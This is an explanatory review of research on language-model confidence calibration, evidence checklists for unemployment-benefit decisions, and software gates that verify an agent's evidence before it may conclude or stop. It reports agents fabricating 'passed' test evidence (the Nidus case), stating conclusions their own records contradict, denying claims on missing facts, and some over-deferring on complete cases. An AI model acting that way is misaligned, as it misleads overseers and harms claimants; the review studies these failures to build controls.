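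Smaller models tend to be more overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of solving it before acting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its success rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

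Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether an agent's estimate of its chance of success improves as it works and learns more about the task. They asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 500 software tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. Models trained to reason did no better than the others.

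Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act sensibly on their estimates. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so it made sense to accept a contract only when the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts.

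Seeing the results of earlier contracts helped some models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. This improvement came almost entirely from accepting fewer contracts, as Sonnet did not get better at picking the right ones. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and roughly broke even. These are older models, but the result suggests that a correct decision rule helps a model little if its probability estimates are wrong.

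### Confidence while a model is reasoning

Some systems have the model rate its confidence after each reasoning step, so that it can go back when its confidence drops. This only works if its confidence falls when it makes a mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested four open models on school and competition mathematics. After every step, the model rated its confidence in that step and in all the work so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each solution without seeing the ratings. Its answer matched a human check exactly on 28 of 30 solutions.

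Across 2,017 solutions with errors, average confidence in the work so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first mistake. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at that step in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in at most 1.6% for the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.561, which is close to chance.

The models' confidence in a whole solution also didn't account for the risk of error adding up across steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right if the earlier steps are right, the chance that all six are right is about 74%. But at the first error, the models' confidence in the whole solution was on average within half a point of their confidence in the latest step.

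The models did respond to external doubt. Theron replaced the stated confidence at the mistaken step with either 10% or 95% and let the model continue. Inserting 10% raised the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. But inserting 10% after a correct step made models abandon good work. The worst result was a drop of 22.8 percentage points in correct answers, which occurred when Llama was instructed to recheck whenever confidence was below 50%.

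If doubt adds g points after a real error and removes d points after a correct step, an outside monitor's warnings would therefore have to be right at least d / (g + d) of the time to avoid a net loss. For Llama under that instruction, g was 15.9 and d was 22.8, so at least 59% of the warnings would have to be right.

None of the four models is recent or larger than 15 billion parameters, and Theron used only problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Current reasoning models may notice more of their mistakes. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a steady 97% confidence as a sign that a model has checked its work.

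### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them to guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, so developers who select models for high scores will select models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

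They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 75% it loses 3 (the paper prints 2, which is a slip).

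The same formula applies to the benefits office. Compared with a referral, a right decision saves 5 and a wrong one loses 95, which is 19 times as much. The formula gives the same penalty, 19, for a threshold of 95%.

The argument is clearly right about the incentive, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from it. The experiment by Joren and colleagues is some evidence, since a small model no longer abstained at all after training on questions that all had answers. The argument is also a better explanation of why models answer at all than of why they state 98% confidence, since a test that ignores the stated number rewards neither inflating it nor making it accurate.

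Kalai and colleagues add that access to search doesn't remove the problem, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### Training a model to report accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated number counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, called RLCR, subtracts the Brier penalty. If a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

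reward = a − (q − a)²

A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01. Under this formula, a model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². The expected reward is therefore highest for the answer most likely to be right.

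The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. The model therefore had to learn how confident to be when the evidence was incomplete. They compared it with the untrained model and with a version trained with the ordinary reward.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | ECE, unfamiliar tasks |
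|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also halved the error on six unfamiliar question sets compared with training on the ordinary reward. Ordinary training harmed calibration only on those unfamiliar sets, although the paper makes the claim more generally. On HotpotQA, ordinary training reduced the error, probably because the model became right more often while remaining confident.

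Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the prompt.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still far too large for a 95% threshold. When the trained model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, it also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers, and the total could exceed 100% even though only one of them could be right. RLCR also never rewards abstaining. When both necessary paragraphs are missing, the best policy is to guess and state low confidence, so a model can do well without ever saying which fact it lacks.

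### When a score may guide a high-stakes decision

An office that wants to act on a confidence score first needs test results from its own cases. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026), a review of how systems can adjust their reliance on language models, points out that a test estimates reliability only for inputs like those in the test. The sample must also be large enough. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of high-confidence answers are wrong, the office must check at least 59 of them at random and find no errors, or at least 93 if it finds one. To be equally sure that fewer than 0.5% are wrong, it must check about 600 and find no errors.

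Those checks need reliable answers to compare against. Yeom and colleagues compared their automatic marker with human reviewers and found that it accepted many wrong multiple-choice answers. Using it would have reduced the measured difference in accuracy between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8. For benefit claims, the reference decisions should come from files where the fact-finding was complete. Otherwise the test may reward a model for repeating an adjudicator's premature guess.

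The mix of cases must also stay stable. Suppose high-confidence answers are right 99% of the time on routine claims and 70% of the time on pay-cut claims. If pay-cut claims make up 10% of cases, overall accuracy is 96.1%, which passes the 95% threshold. If a recession raises their share to 30%, accuracy falls to 90.3% and acting costs 9.7 per claim, although the model hasn't changed. Even before the recession, acting on a pay-cut claim cost 30 on average. The office should therefore test each type of claim separately, and test again when the model, the prompt or the language changes.

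Finally, the office has to know what errors and checks cost. Samani and Atkeson give an example in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks, 45 of them invalid. It accepted 38 of the invalid plans, so the 100 checks caught only seven errors, and it also rejected one valid plan. If an error cost 100 and a check cost 5, the checks would save 700 and cost 500, plus any loss from rejecting the valid plan. If an error cost 50, they would save only 350 and would not be worth making. Wrong denials and wrong approvals also harm different people in different ways, so they may need separate thresholds.

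A score can satisfy all these conditions and still permit decisions without sufficient evidence. If an error cost 40 and a referral 5, the threshold would be 87.5%, and the system that denies every claim with 90% confidence would exceed it. Where even rare errors matter, Samani and Atkeson recommend an independently verified mechanism that prevents the system from carrying them out, however reliable the model is estimated to be.

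## Checklists that the model fills in itself

Even an accurate confidence score doesn't show an adjudicator which fact is missing. One remedy is to replace the question of whether there is enough evidence with a checklist. The model lists the facts that the decision requires, marks each one as established or not, and decides only if nothing important is left open. Afane and colleagues built such a system, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), for Colorado's unemployment claims and compared it with four commercial systems in April 2026.

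### Four commercial systems on Colorado claims

The test has 250 questions on Colorado unemployment law. They cover workers who quit, workers dismissed for misconduct, people who may not be available for work, and some general points of law. In 111 questions, the facts are complete. In the other 139 (56%), the researchers withheld one to four decisive facts, so the right response is "inconclusive".

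Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM (Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents) received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through RAG. With a plain prompt, they answered 84–90% of the complete cases correctly but recognised an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases as incomplete.

Sonnet denied benefits in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. It seems to have treated missing information about a requirement as a failure to meet it. Cases with one missing fact were the hardest to recognise as incomplete, because they look nearly complete. Sonnet and NotebookLM each recognised 7% of them. GPT-5.2 recognised 70% of the cases with four missing facts.

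These errors were partly due to the prompt, which included the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and gave no hint that a determination might be impossible. The 15% therefore describes what these systems do when asked for a decision, and is weak evidence about whether they can recognise a gap in the evidence.

### Stricter instructions

The researchers then used a stricter prompt with three of the systems. They instructed the systems to answer "Inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name the facts needed, and to check every statutory requirement, deadline and threshold. They also told the systems to assume that the claimant was available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the question indicated otherwise, so that these routine checks wouldn't count as gaps.

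| System | Complete, plain | Incomplete, plain | Complete, stricter | Incomplete, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5.2 tripled its score on incomplete cases, but it now got almost a third of the complete ones wrong, probably by asking for facts it didn't need. Afane and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between deciding and deferring, but their evidence comes mostly from GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 gained 50 points on incomplete cases and lost two points, or about two cases, on complete ones. Sonnet improved on both. The medical scoring test by Watanabe and colleagues also had mixed results.

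More elaborate prompts did not remove the trade-off for GPT-5.2. The researchers kept the stricter instructions and added one of five established techniques, such as reasoning step by step or having several copies of the model debate. All five made the model more willing to decide. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, scored 87% on complete cases and 57% on incomplete ones. When the researchers also told the model to look systematically for gaps, it became too cautious again, and step-by-step reasoning scored 74% on complete cases and 87% on incomplete ones. A technique that explores several lines of reasoning reached 96% on incomplete cases but only 53% on complete ones. None of the ten combinations reached 75% on both.

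### The pay-cut claim in three stages

SPEC runs Sonnet 4.5 several times, each time with a different job. It first copies the relevant passages of the statute, the guide and the case law in full and word for word. A planning step then writes instructions suited to the claim, and three agents work through the claim in turn. Their rules apply to the pay-cut claim as follows.

1. **Extracting the requirements.** The first agent turns the passages into a checklist and makes no judgement about the claim. The list has the two required elements, an unreasonable cut and an objection to it. Below them come the considerations, such as the employer's finances. Any relevant court rulings go in a third part.
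2. **Comparing them with the facts.** The second agent marks each item "satisfied", quoting the words that satisfy it, or "unaddressed". For the employer's finances, it can quote the budget constraints. For the objection, it has nothing to quote. It then decides whether each unaddressed item is critical or simply doesn't apply. The guidance also has a rule about lost overtime pay, for instance, which doesn't apply because her hourly rate fell.
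3. **Supervisory review.** The third agent checks the marks against the law and can change "satisfied" to "unaddressed". It also reconsiders each gap, asking whether the missing fact matters to the outcome and whether it follows from the stated ones. Her leaving within a week suggests that she rejected the new rate, but she could have done that without a word to her employer. The objection should stay open.

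SPEC should then return "inconclusive" and list what the adjudicator needs to find out. If the third agent finds no critical gap, a final step writes the determination.

Throughout, the agents accept any stated fact that nothing else in the file contradicts. They may not treat missing information as favouring either side, as Sonnet seems to have done with the plain prompt. A disagreement between the worker and the employer about a decisive fact counts as a critical gap.

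Like the formula in the first section, the two marks don't distinguish a requirement that has failed from one that is still open. SPEC still got 90% of the ineligible cases right, so the model evidently makes this distinction at some point, but the checklist doesn't record it.

### What the checklist adds

SPEC was right on 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. It runs on Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with other ways of using the same model.

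| Setup with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Stricter instructions | 90% | 44% |
| SPEC with one agent doing all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
| SPEC without a separate extractor | 85% | 73% |
| SPEC without a separate supervisor | 85% | 70% |
| SPEC with the same fixed prompts for every claim | 86% | 83% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |

A single agent that writes the checklist, fills it in and reviews it achieves most of the improvement on incomplete cases. That version scored 31 points higher than stricter instructions alone. The checklist may not account for all of the improvement, because SPEC also retrieves its passages differently and tailors its prompts to each claim.

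Dividing the work among three agents added another 14 points. Afane and colleagues consider the supervisor the most important of the three, because merging its job with fact-checking lowered the score on incomplete cases from 89% to 70%, or by about 26 cases. But the single-agent version, which also lacks a separate supervisor, scored 75%. The three merged versions scored within seven cases of one another, so the results are stronger evidence for keeping the jobs separate than for the importance of any one agent.

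How evenly SPEC balances deciding and deferring also depends on the model. With Gemini 3, it did well on complete cases but was less reliable at finding gaps. With GPT-5.2, it deferred readily on incomplete cases but was more cautious on complete ones. SPEC therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, although it struck a good balance with Sonnet 4.5.

### How far to trust the 89%

With 111 complete and 139 incomplete cases, each 89% figure could be off by five or six points by chance. The test's design is a bigger concern.

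Afane and colleagues made the incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones. In a real file, a fact is often present but vague, or the two sides give different accounts, or it is unclear whether the law requires the fact at all. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing SPEC on actual adjudication records. Checklists are particularly well suited to finding deleted facts, because the matching item is left blank. But if the worker had written "I told them this wasn't right", the second agent would have to judge whether that amounts to an objection.

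The same researchers wrote the questions, decided which facts were decisive, and designed SPEC. They used Colorado's guides to write the questions, and SPEC draws its checklists from the same guides. This is reasonable in that an adjudicator would use them too, but it means the test measures how well SPEC recovers a list its designers already had in mind. They don't report a separate set of questions for developing the prompts or any labelling by independent adjudicators, so some of SPEC's advantage may come from a close fit between its rules and the answer key.

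Outsiders can check only part of this. Afane and colleagues have published the 250 questions with their labels, the code and the prompts, but they can't publish the guides, which are internal state documents. Another team could run SPEC on Colorado's public statutes instead, though any difference in score might only reflect the change in source material.

SPEC's advantage also depends on the share of incomplete cases. Afane and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger in practice, because real adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. They are right about the plain prompts, but a calculation for 1,000 claims, assuming that 870 are incomplete and the accuracy rates stay the same, shows no larger advantage over GPT-5.2 with stricter instructions.

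| System | Incomplete claims decided too early | Complete claims wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 96 | 14 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2, stricter instructions | 87 | 42 | 87% |
| "More facts needed" every time | 0 | 130 | 87% |

SPEC's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from nine points to two, and the remaining lead comes entirely from the complete claims. It could still be useful, because each error on a complete claim may delay or deny a payment. But SPEC would also decide 96 claims too early, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it "eliminates baseline presumptuousness".

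The 87% figure is uncertain. It comes from *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which eight Colorado adjudicators worked on 200 past claims. All the claims involved workers who had quit, and the researchers selected them partly by whether the original adjudicator had asked follow-up questions. Adjudicators may also ask about facts that aren't legally decisive.

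Nobody in either study used SPEC to handle claims. Magesh and colleagues tested a different tool, which drafted follow-up questions for adjudicators to edit. It made no measurable difference to the average quality of their questions or the time they spent on them, compared with when they worked alone. SPEC's lists of missing facts might be more useful, but we can't tell that from its benchmark score.

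### Checklists that direct a search

SPEC works on a fixed file and leaves people to find the missing facts. When the missing facts are in a document collection, a system can use its list of gaps to decide what to search for next.

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) builds a search loop around such a list. A model breaks the question into up to four searches and discards irrelevant results. It then lists the findings the question requires, those the evidence confirms, and the gaps that remain. If there are gaps, it writes new searches to fill them. For the question about when the director of *Parasite* was born, the first round might confirm that Bong Joon-ho is the director, and the second would search for his date of birth. The loop ends when the model finds no gaps, or after three rounds.

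The main tests used Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. On HotpotQA, FAIR-RAG scored 0.447 for word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.370 for the best earlier method. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the checklist. When limited to one round, the system answered after its first check whatever the check found, so the checklist could not affect the answer. It still scored 0.398, so more than a third of the improvement must come from other parts of the design.

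A second round raised the score to 0.447, and a third added nothing. The second round involves both more searching and better-targeted searching, and separating their effects would require a version that searches again without a checklist. Aghajani Asl and colleagues chose not to test one, arguing that it would resemble the earlier methods, which FAIR-RAG already beats. But FAIR-RAG beat those methods even with only one round, so it must differ from them in more than its checklist.

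Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, did remove the component that judges sufficiency. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, using about 2,500 snapshots of searches in progress that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. After each search, the judge classifies the evidence as sufficient or insufficient and, if it is insufficient, describes each gap in a fixed form. In the *Parasite* example, the form would list "Bong Joon-ho" as the target and "date of birth" as the missing attribute. Ordinary code adds those words to the original question and searches again, up to four times.

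| Version of S2G-RAG | Exactly correct answers, HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3% |
| Gaps written as free text | 41.5% |
| Untrained judge | 39.2% |
| No judge | 27.5% |

Removing the judge lowered performance by 15.8 points, far more than any other change. This is better evidence for an explicit check than FAIR-RAG provides, but it has a similar limitation. Without the judge, the system loses both its decision about when to stop and its list of what to look for. Finding out which matters more would require testing a judge that answers only "sufficient" or "insufficient". The fixed form matters little, since describing the gap in an ordinary sentence instead lowered performance by only 1.8 points.

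The judge erred mostly on the side of caution. In a separate run with GPT-4o-mini reading the evidence, the judge rated the evidence sufficient on 6.44% of all questions even though the search had not found all the necessary pages, and insufficient on 31.60% even though it had. Because the caption gives both figures as shares of all questions, the error rate among questions that lacked a page would be higher than 6.44%. Some of the 31.60% may not be errors, because the researchers checked only whether the search had found the right pages, and the system might not have kept the right sentences from them.

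Both systems answer when they run out of searches, even if gaps remain. One question in the S2G-RAG test was which national historic district is near a village in Philipstown, New York. The judge found the evidence insufficient after every search, but the system still answered "Cold Spring Historic District". The correct answer was Valhalla Highlands Historic District. FAIR-RAG is designed to state plainly when the evidence falls short, but the prompt in its benchmark tests told the model to give only the answer. In both systems, the checklist improves the search but does not allow the model to decline to answer.

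### A model still marks every item

Code can enforce the order of the stages. SPEC's final step can't run until the three agents have finished, and S2G-RAG's code can send a question to the answering model early only if the judge has declared the evidence sufficient. But a model still decides whether each item on the list is met, and it can make the same mistakes as it would if asked a single question about the whole file.

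FAIR-RAG shows how unreliable a small model can be at judging whether it has enough evidence. A larger model marked these judgements as correct 72–83% of the time on the three datasets whose questions combine several facts, and 54% of the time on simpler trivia questions. The researchers traced 24.5% of a sample of 200 wrong final answers to this step, where the model either misread the evidence or declared it complete too soon.

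The marks also depend on how much the model is allowed to infer. FAIR-RAG's prompt requires the model to draw conclusions from strong clues, such as a person's nationality from their place of birth, and forbids it to reply that the evidence "does not explicitly state" something. For trivia, these rules probably increase the number of correct answers, but in a benefits claim they could lead a model to guess at missing facts.

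SPEC's agents have stricter rules, but the supervisor may still accept a fact as a reasonable inference. The quotations help a person who reviews the list, and software could easily confirm that the quoted words appear in the file. That check would pass "quit within one week of the pay cut taking effect" even if the model had cited it as proof that she objected. In the Colorado test, SPEC still decided about 15 of the 139 incomplete cases after running every stage in the right order.

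## Checklists enforced by code

When a requirement is a plain fact in a record, ordinary software can check it without a model. Software can also block a conclusion that the results don't support. PRIME, which Khosravi and Huo published in October 2026, does both.

### The four parts

PRIME fixes the requirements before it reads any evidence. A person or a model lists the combinations of checks that justify each conclusion, using only a description of the task and the available checks. The software confirms that this list is well formed and stores a hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone edited the list. It allows checks to run only after this step, so an agent can't remove a failed check from the requirements.

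To test this step, Khosravi and Huo used 70 pairs of cases with the same description but different evidence. Both cases in a pair always received the same list. When the researchers deliberately leaked the true values and the answer key to the list-writing procedure, 79% of the pairs received different lists. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes the same principle for software development. A model's steps may vary from run to run, but the rule for accepting its result must stay fixed while the model works.

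The checks are small pieces of code. One might test whether a field in a record contains a severity rating. The agent can choose which check to run, but the code produces the result. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) uses the term "hard evidence" for results that someone can accept without trusting the agent. The term covers the result of rerunning a test suite, but not an agent's own report that the tests passed.

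PRIME writes each result to an evidence record that the agent can see but not edit. *Nidus* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted engineering, shows why this matters. During development, an agent submitted made-up evidence, marked "passed", for features it had never tested. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a system for coding agents, an agent cannot change the official state by editing a status file, because a separate program accepts or rejects every update.

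A record can also be genuine but out of date. *Loop Engineering* (2026) therefore ties each entry to the version of the software that was checked, so a test result no longer counts once the code changes. It also treats different kinds of evidence as support for different claims. For example, a successful test on a programmer's machine doesn't establish that the service works for its users.

Finally, the gate compares the record with the list. Let z be the record and P(d) the set of combinations that justify a conclusion d. The gate allows these conclusions:

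Auth(z) = {c : z completes some p ∈ P(d), where d is c or a stronger conclusion}

A record that justifies a strong conclusion also justifies the weaker ones. Software then writes the answer from fixed templates, because an agent writing freely could overstate a conclusion that the gate allowed.

### A vulnerability report, check by check

In Khosravi and Huo's vulnerability-report example, every accepted report needs a description. Combination A adds a severity rating and a curator's review, and combination B adds a reference to a published advisory and a web address for it. If the agent has established only the description, it may report nothing else. The table shows one possible report, which lacks the curator's review.

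| Check | Result | A still needs | B still needs | Strongest conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | description, severity, review | description, reference, address | none |
| Description | present | severity, review | reference, address | "has a description" |
| Severity rating | present | review | reference, address | "has a description" |
| Curator's review | missing | impossible | reference, address | "has a description" |
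| Advisory reference | present | impossible | address | "has a description" |
| Web address | present | impossible | nothing | "ready for investigation" |

PRIME also uses the list to guide the agent's next check. It picks the strongest conclusion that the agent could still establish within the remaining budget, and then the combination that needs the fewest checks. After the severity rating, A needs one more result and B needs two, so PRIME points the agent to the curator's review. When that check fails, PRIME switches to B.

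If the agent tries to accept the report at this point, the gate blocks it. If the agent tries to settle for "has a description", PRIME withholds that answer because B could still succeed. It sends a reminder when the agent tries to stop, up to three times. If the completion option is on, the software runs the remaining checks once the agent stops for good.

A combination can also require a condition to be false, which is important for denials. With a gate, denying the pay-cut claim because the worker never objected would require a recorded finding that she didn't object. If that entry were blank, the gate would block both approval and denial on this ground until someone asked her.

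### Telling the model the rules and enforcing them

Khosravi and Huo tested whether a model will follow the requirements without a gate if it is shown them along with its own results. They used 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B and could make up to 20 tool requests per task. The researchers gave it more information in stages, and then added the gate.

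| What the agent had | Unsupported conclusions | Answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and tools | 13.0% | 59.0% | 17.9 |
| + an instruction to verify | 19.9% | 49.6% | 10.0 |
| + the list of checks | 22.3% | 89.9% | 26.9 |
| + the accepted combinations | 22.3% | 98.5% | 32.7 |
| + its own evidence record | 26.7% | 99.0% | 38.0 |
| All of this and the gate | 0% | 99.0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 100% | 45.5 |
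| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 100% | 59.2 |

The first column of figures gives the share of all tasks, and the second gives the share of the 396 tasks whose records support at least one conclusion. A correct conclusion scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100 depending on its strength. The highest possible average is 59.2, because many records support only a weaker conclusion or none.

Unsupported conclusions rose from 13.0% to 26.7% of tasks as the agent saw more information, mostly because it answered more often. The published figures imply that between 20% and 27% of its conclusions were unsupported at the start, compared with 27% (128 of 466) when it had all the information. More information therefore made the agent more useful but did not make its conclusions more reliable. In 67 cases, the agent reported a conclusion even though its own record, which it could see, showed that every combination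 of checks that could have justified the conclusion included a failed one.

The rate fell to zero with the gate, but the design guaranteed this. The gate enforces the same requirements that the researchers scored against, and the checks always return the true value, so any working gate would score zero. Similarly, the enforced stopping rule for failing searches was bound to make agents stop. The 26.7% is more informative because it measures how often this model reported conclusions that broke rules it could see.

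That rate depends on the model and the tasks. With the same information and no gate, gpt-oss-20b reported unsupported conclusions on 17.7% of tasks and Mistral-Small-24B on 19.4%. Qwen2.5-7B did so on only 0.4%, because it hardly ever answered. None of these is a leading commercial model.

Khosravi and Huo also made unsupported conclusions easy to reach. In 199 tasks, they set at least one requirement that the record couldn't meet, and some of these requirements are odd. One requires the value "True-alt" in a field that can only be true or false. A model that accepts an advisory marked as reviewed breaks that rule, but its answer isn't unreasonable. On real trial registrations, with requirements drawn from a regulation, the same agent without a gate almost never overstated its conclusions.

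### What the gate costs

The gate alone lowered the score from 38.0 to 30.1. After the gate rejected a strong conclusion, the agent tended to report the first conclusion that passed instead of looking for more evidence.

The 38.0 overstates how well the agent without a gate performed, though, because the scoring credits correct conclusions that the agent never checked and doesn't penalize unsupported ones. A model that answered without reading any records scored 30.3, about the same as the agent with the gate, while reporting unsupported conclusions on 42.1% of tasks. If the scoring deducted more than about 30 points for each unsupported conclusion, which is less than the weakest correct conclusion receives, the gate alone would improve the agent's score.

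Guidance raised the score to 45.5. When the agent stops without an accepted answer, the software reports the strongest conclusion the record allows, and these reports supplied 35.0 of the 45.5 points. Completion raised the score to the maximum of 59.2 and added less than one check per task on average.

A simpler design would let the agent finish, then reject any unsupported answer and ask again. Rejecting an answer changes what the agent reports but adds no evidence. Khosravi and Huo calculated that even a perfect filter with unlimited retries would score at most 43.5 on the evidence collected by the agent without a gate.

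Allowing partial conclusions also helps. When the gate accepted only the strongest conclusion, the agent answered just 9.8% of the answerable tasks and scored 8.1. A benefits office could similarly let its system record that the worker quit after a 29% pay cut while leaving open whether she objected.

The maximum score is weak evidence for using an agent, because a fixed script with no language model also scored 59.2. If the software already specifies where to find each fact, an organisation can run the checks without a model. A model is more useful when it isn't clear where to look.

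Khosravi and Huo tested this with three possible locations for each fact. When the budget was the minimum needed to support the strongest conclusion, PRIME scored 51.5 without completion, and a script that tried the locations in order scored 40.3. With twice the budget, the script scored 58.5, while the agent stopped early and scored 48.8. Mistral-Small-24B chose locations so poorly that it did worse than the script even with the smaller budget.

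### Checking an answer before an agent may stop

PRIME's checks have yes-or-no results. Many agents instead have to return a figure calculated from several tool results, so a gate must also check the calculation. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested such a gate, called Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT). To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that gives each required value, the tool results behind it and the calculation that produced it. Suppose the task is to total a shop's orders for March. The software then works through these steps.

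1. It confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and matches the current evidence record.
2. It rejects duplicate or conflicting entries, and confirms that the certificate includes every required value and no forbidden extras.
3. It confirms that each cited tool result exists, that the call succeeded and that the result is valid. An order that the agent invented would fail here.
4. It compares the subject and dates of those results with the task. April's orders would fail here.
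5. It confirms that the task allows the stated calculation. An average would fail here.
6. It repeats the calculation. A total that differs by more than a set tolerance would fail here.

If any step fails, the software returns a code for the reason and the agent must continue. The agent must also continue if the checking software crashes, so a crash can't let an answer through.

Liu ran agents on 22 synthetic tasks, three times from each of two starting points. In 66 runs, the agent started with all the evidence it needed. In the other 66, something was missing or wrong, but the agent could still fix it. The main comparison was with a controller reproduced from an existing agent program. Liu also tested a critic, a language model that read the whole trace of the agent's work and judged whether the agent could stop.

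| What decides when to stop | Stopped without support (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Continued needlessly (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Model critic reading the whole trace | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |

ECT had 97 supported completions, compared with 92 for the controller, so it didn't avoid premature endings just by stopping agents from finishing. The difference could be due to chance, but it is good evidence that ECT's strictness prevented few completions, if any. ECT took 0.9 more decisions, about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run than the controller, and cost about a quarter of a US cent more.

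The controller was easy to beat. Its core has shortcuts that approve an answer without consulting a model. In an earlier test on 288 faulty cases, that core approved 252, as many as a rule that accepted any claim to have finished. The faults in that test also matched the things ECT checks, so ECT's score of zero is weak evidence of how it handles errors its designer didn't foresee. The later test added three new kinds of fault, and ECT again ended none of its 18 runs prematurely, compared with six for the controller.

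The model critic, which had access to the whole trace, is a fairer comparison. It let the agent stop without support in 18 runs, made it continue needlessly in 21, and had the fewest supported completions, so it wasn't simply too cautious or too lenient. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a stronger model might make a better critic.

### Other ways to control a conclusion

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that lets a coding agent mark its work as "tested" or "done" only when the record has valid evidence for the current version of the code. The researchers injected faults and counted how often the result passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with a plain loop, in 14 with a reviewer but no gate, and in 2 when the agent had to pass the review before continuing. The improvement over the plain loop is only 1.6 percentage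 points, based on 24 tasks and one family of models. But the results are further evidence that enforcing a review works better than just supplying one.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, control a different kind of conclusion, the most likely cause of a security alert. Their software keeps a probability for each possible cause and updates it after every check. It chooses the next check by how much it should reduce uncertainty for its cost. The expected reduction from check a is

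EIG(a) = H(p) − Σ P(o | a) · H(p after o)

Here p is the current set of probabilities, o is a possible result, and H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the probabilities are.

One alert reports failed logins and web errors. Nine possible causes each start with a probability of 0.111. The software finds that the traffic comes from normal sources, which raises four of them to 0.238 each. The pattern of requests is also normal, which raises three of those four to 0.327. The software then finds an administration panel open to the network without a login, which raises that cause to 0.966. HESP accepts a cause once its probability reaches 0.8 and a current observation supports it, so the investigation ends.

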